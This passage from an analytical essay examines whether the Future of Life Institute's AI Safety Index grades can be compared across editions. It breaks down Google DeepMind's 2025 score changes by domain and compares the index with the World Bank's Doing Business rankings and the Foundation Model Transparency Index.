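Comparing returning reviewers' marks would take much less work. For Winter 2025, FLI would only need to recalculate the scores without the two newcomers. The marks have to be compared within each domain, though, because a reviewer's summer marks for Governance can't be compared with their winter marks for Risk Assessment. Probably only two people marked most domains in Summer 2025, so many of these comparisons would rely on one or two reviewers.

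FLI could publish the returning reviewers' average grades without naming anyone. If only one reviewer graded a domain in both editions, FLI could combine several domains to keep that reviewer's grades private.

Grading invented companies, or anchor cases, would also show whether the returning reviewers' own standards had changed. FLI could write evidence files for three of them, one weak, one middling and one strong, and have every panel grade them along with the real companies. If the middling company's score rose from 1.7 to 2.1 on the same file, the panel would have become 0.4 points more lenient toward companies like it. V-Dem, the democracy dataset, uses short invented cases for the same purpose. FLI would need several cases because a panel may become more lenient toward weak companies only, as the winter panel perhaps did with DeepSeek.

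Using anchor cases has drawbacks. The winter panel had ten days to mark eight companies, and three anchor cases would have added over a third to the work. Returning reviewers might remember their earlier marks for these cases and repeat them. FLI also can't apply the method to past editions, because those panels didn't mark any anchor cases.

A fall in an anchor's score would also be hard to interpret. A later panel could reasonably give the same file a lower mark because more capable models need better tests. Adjusting real companies' scores to cancel out that fall would remove a justified penalty from those that hadn't kept up. FLI could reduce the problem by stating in each file how capable the invented company's models are.

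DeepSeek and Google DeepMind are the closest things to anchors in the existing data, because their flagship models were the same in both 2025 editions. Both companies gained about a point in Risk Assessment, as one would expect if grading had become more generous. But in Current Harms, DeepSeek rose and Google DeepMind fell, so a single change in grading severity can't explain both results. Both are also poor anchors because they kept doing things that could affect their grades, and FLI kept updating its files on them.

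Ordinary readers can use only the fourth remedy. It estimates how far the scale moved by averaging the changes of the companies graded in both editions, then subtracts that average from each company's change.

### Google DeepMind from Summer to Winter 2025

The table lists the possible causes of each step. The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's summer and winter reports.

| Domain | Summer to Winter | Change | What the company did or disclosed | What changed in the measurement |
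|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C- (1.80) to C+ (2.68) | +0.88 | Disclosed that it pays its outside testers, which counted against it | More reviewers; evidence presented differently |
| Current Harms | C+ (2.50) to C (2.10) | -0.40 | Kept the same model; drew criticism over its link to the chatbot company Character.AI | Two attack tests replaced by other benchmarks; probably one more reviewer |
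| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.50) to C+ (2.45) | +0.95 | Added manipulation and misalignment to its framework | More reviewers; SaferAI's role changed |
| Existential Safety | D- (0.77) to D (1.15) | +0.38 | Extended its framework to scheming by models | More reviewers |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.00) to C- (1.80) | +0.80 | Described its whistleblowing policy in the survey | Lobbying moved out; more reviewers |
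| Information Sharing | B (3.00) to C (2.28) | -0.72 | Answered the survey; opposed a second California safety bill | Lobbying and three other indicators moved in; more reviewers |

The steps add up to the published change, apart from rounding:

(0.88 - 0.40 + 0.95 + 0.38 + 0.80 - 0.72) / 6 = 0.315

Changes in Google DeepMind's conduct seem to explain little of the rise in its Risk Assessment score. In both editions, FLI's evidence on biological and chemical risks listed the same three public benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the summer grading sheets, FLI labeled Google DeepMind's account of these tests "moderate" in detail and Anthropic's "high". The winter sheets describe the companies' methods without such labels, so reviewers no longer had a ready-made reason to score Google DeepMind below Anthropic. Removing the labels can't have mattered much, though, because Anthropic's score rose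 by 0.68 as well.

The case for a real improvement by Google DeepMind is strongest in Safety Frameworks. Reviewers in Winter 2025 already praised its additions on manipulation and misalignment, so it must have made them before that edition's cut-off. But OpenAI, which hadn't changed its framework, and DeepSeek, which had none, each gained 0.55 points. If more generous marking raised Google DeepMind's score by the same amount, the new text explains about 0.40 points of its gain in Safety Frameworks, or 0.07 points of its overall score.

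Lobbying links the two lowest rows. Its move out of Governance & Accountability could explain about 0.25 of the 0.80 points gained there. The rest could come from the company's survey answers, the additional reviewers, or both.

In Information Sharing, not all of the new indicators were bad for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute credited it with taking part in the EU code, and it had also joined the Seoul commitments. Suppose that reviewers gave it an A for each of these, an F for lobbying and an F for not endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, and would have given it a B on the six old indicators:

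(6 × 3.0 + 2 × 4.0 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 2.60

This is a C+, so the new list could account for 0.40 of the 0.72 points lost. The company's conduct may also explain some of the fall, since reviewers now cited its opposition to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as well as to the earlier SB 1047.

A change in who marked each domain could also explain every step. The last column of the next table shows the average mark the added reviewers would have had to give if the summer reviewers marked exactly as before. The numbers of reviewers, one to three per domain in the summer and three to six in the winter, are guesses based on the decimals in the published scores.

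| Domain | Google DeepMind's change | Average change of the seven companies | Left over | Average needed from added reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | +0.88 | +0.84 | +0.04 | 3.1 |
| Current Harms | -0.40 | -0.35 | -0.05 | 1.3 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.95 | +0.51 | +0.44 | 2.9 |
| Existential Safety | +0.38 | +0.20 | +0.18 | 1.5 |
| Governance & Accountability | +0.80 | +0.01 | +0.79 | 2.3 |
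| Information Sharing | -0.72 | +0.25 | -0.97 | 2.1 |
| Overall | +0.32 | +0.24 | +0.08 | – |

None of these marks would be surprising. In Current Harms, one additional reviewer giving Google DeepMind a D+ would have been enough. The returning reviewers' marks would be most useful for Safety Frameworks. If their marks rose similarly, the new framework would be a much more likely cause.

### What is left after subtracting the average

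Google DeepMind rose 0.32 points, and the seven companies graded in both editions gained 0.24 points on average. Subtracting that average leaves 0.08 points specific to Google DeepMind. Subtracting the median gain of 0.21 instead leaves 0.11. Either adjustment removes about two thirds or more of its rise.

Google DeepMind's small overall remainder depends on two large differences nearly cancelling out. Its change differed from the average company's by +0.79 and -0.97 in the last two domains of the table, while in Risk Assessment and Current Harms it moved almost exactly as much as the average. The small remainder therefore doesn't mean that little happened at the company or in how reviewers saw it.

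The result also depends on which companies are averaged. DeepSeek and Z.ai gained the most, 0.65 and 0.50 points, perhaps partly because FLI added background on Chinese regulation for reviewers. That background could hardly have raised Google DeepMind's score, so it makes little sense to subtract its effect from Google DeepMind's gain. The four other Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, gained only 0.055 points on average. Google DeepMind gained about 0.27 points more than that, over three times what is left after subtracting the full average.

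Even a well-chosen comparison group leaves a deeper problem, which is that the subtraction also removes real improvement across the industry. Suppose that all seven companies had made their practices better by exactly 0.24 points and the reviewers had marked just as before. Every company would deserve its higher score, but after the subtraction none would seem to have improved. If the measurement changes affect everyone equally, what remains is

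company's conduct effect - average conduct effect

which shows whether a company improved more than its peers, not whether it improved.

This is a serious limitation because AI companies often have reasons to change at the same time. The EU code and California's SB 53 create similar expectations for several of them, and companies can copy one another's documents. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its winter conclusions that several companies had made "visible progress", particularly in transparency and publishing safety frameworks. If that is right, some of the 0.24 points reflected better conduct and shouldn't be subtracted.

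The same calculation for all three pairs of editions gives:

| Editions | Common companies | Average shift | Median shift | Google DeepMind's change | Minus the average | Minus the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to Summer 2025 | 6 | +0.32 | +0.45 | +0.21 | -0.11 | -0.24 |
| Summer to Winter 2025 | 7 | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | 8 | -0.16 | -0.09 | -0.07 | +0.09 | +0.02 |

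Google DeepMind's published score rose twice and then fell. Relative to the average company, it fell once and then rose twice.

In Summer 2026, subtracting the average change means adding 0.16 points to every company's change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud all lost points in that edition, but after the adjustment they would all appear to have improved. This would be fair if the panel had become 0.16 points stricter toward every company. It would be wrong if companies' conduct had really got worse, because a company would then get credit for worsening less than the others. The Future of Life Institute reported that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

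The average also describes that edition poorly, because xAI and DeepSeek lost a combined 1.07 points while the other six companies lost an average of only 0.04. A uniformly stricter panel would not produce this pattern. Subtracting the average change would raise the six companies' adjusted scores mainly because the other two fell so far.

### Doing Business and Chile

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. From 2006 to 2017, Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th. It tended to improve under the conservative president Sebastián Piñera and get worse under the socialist Michelle Bachelet, which made her policies look bad for business.

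Much of this movement came from changes in the method. The Bank had added new topics and changed how it measured old ones. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, apologized to Chile and promised to recalculate the rankings. The economists Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa recalculated the rankings themselves, using the same method and set of countries throughout, and most of the swings disappeared.

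When the Bank changed its method, it recalculated the previous year's results so that readers could compare two consecutive years. But many people compared the originally published ranks over a longer period. FLI's row of arrows encourages the same kind of comparison, and FLI doesn't recalculate even the previous edition's grades.

An outsider could recalculate *Doing Business* scores without the new measurements, because a fixed formula combined separate measurements, such as the number of days it took to register a company. Nobody can do this with the AI Safety Index. Its reviewers give no marks to individual indicators and choose their own weights, so FLI would have to ask them to grade again.

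### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A closer precedent is an index of what AI companies disclose about their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced it, describes it as a frame of reference for judging whether companies become more or less transparent over time, but also says that later editions will adjust the indicators as the field changes.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, and concludes that the earlier progress had been reversed. But only nine indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Another 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 were new.

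Some indicators also became harder on purpose. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but it now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that published the same description in both years could lose the point without becoming less open.

The evidence also changed, because the companies wrote their own transparency reports in 2024 but only seven of the 13 did in 2025. For the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. Mistral lost 37 points, the largest fall Wan and colleagues list, and Anthropic lost five. Meta lost 29 even though it still submitted a report. Google lost six and Amazon two.

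The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but their scores were not directly comparable either, because the first edition relied on public information and the second on reports from the companies. Companies used those reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the rise in scores. They did become more transparent, but they released this information because they had been asked for it.

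Wan and colleagues handled the comparison partly by showing how the old indicators correspond to the new ones and explaining why they made the standards stricter. They also report that two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, up from 85.3% in 2024. This is useful evidence of consistent scoring within an edition, but it doesn't show that the standard stayed the same between editions.

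Their most convincing evidence of a decline comes from individual disclosures. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these figures for its new model. The company had clearly become less open on these points, regardless of any change in the scoring, even though its total score was higher in 2025 (66) than in 2023 (25).
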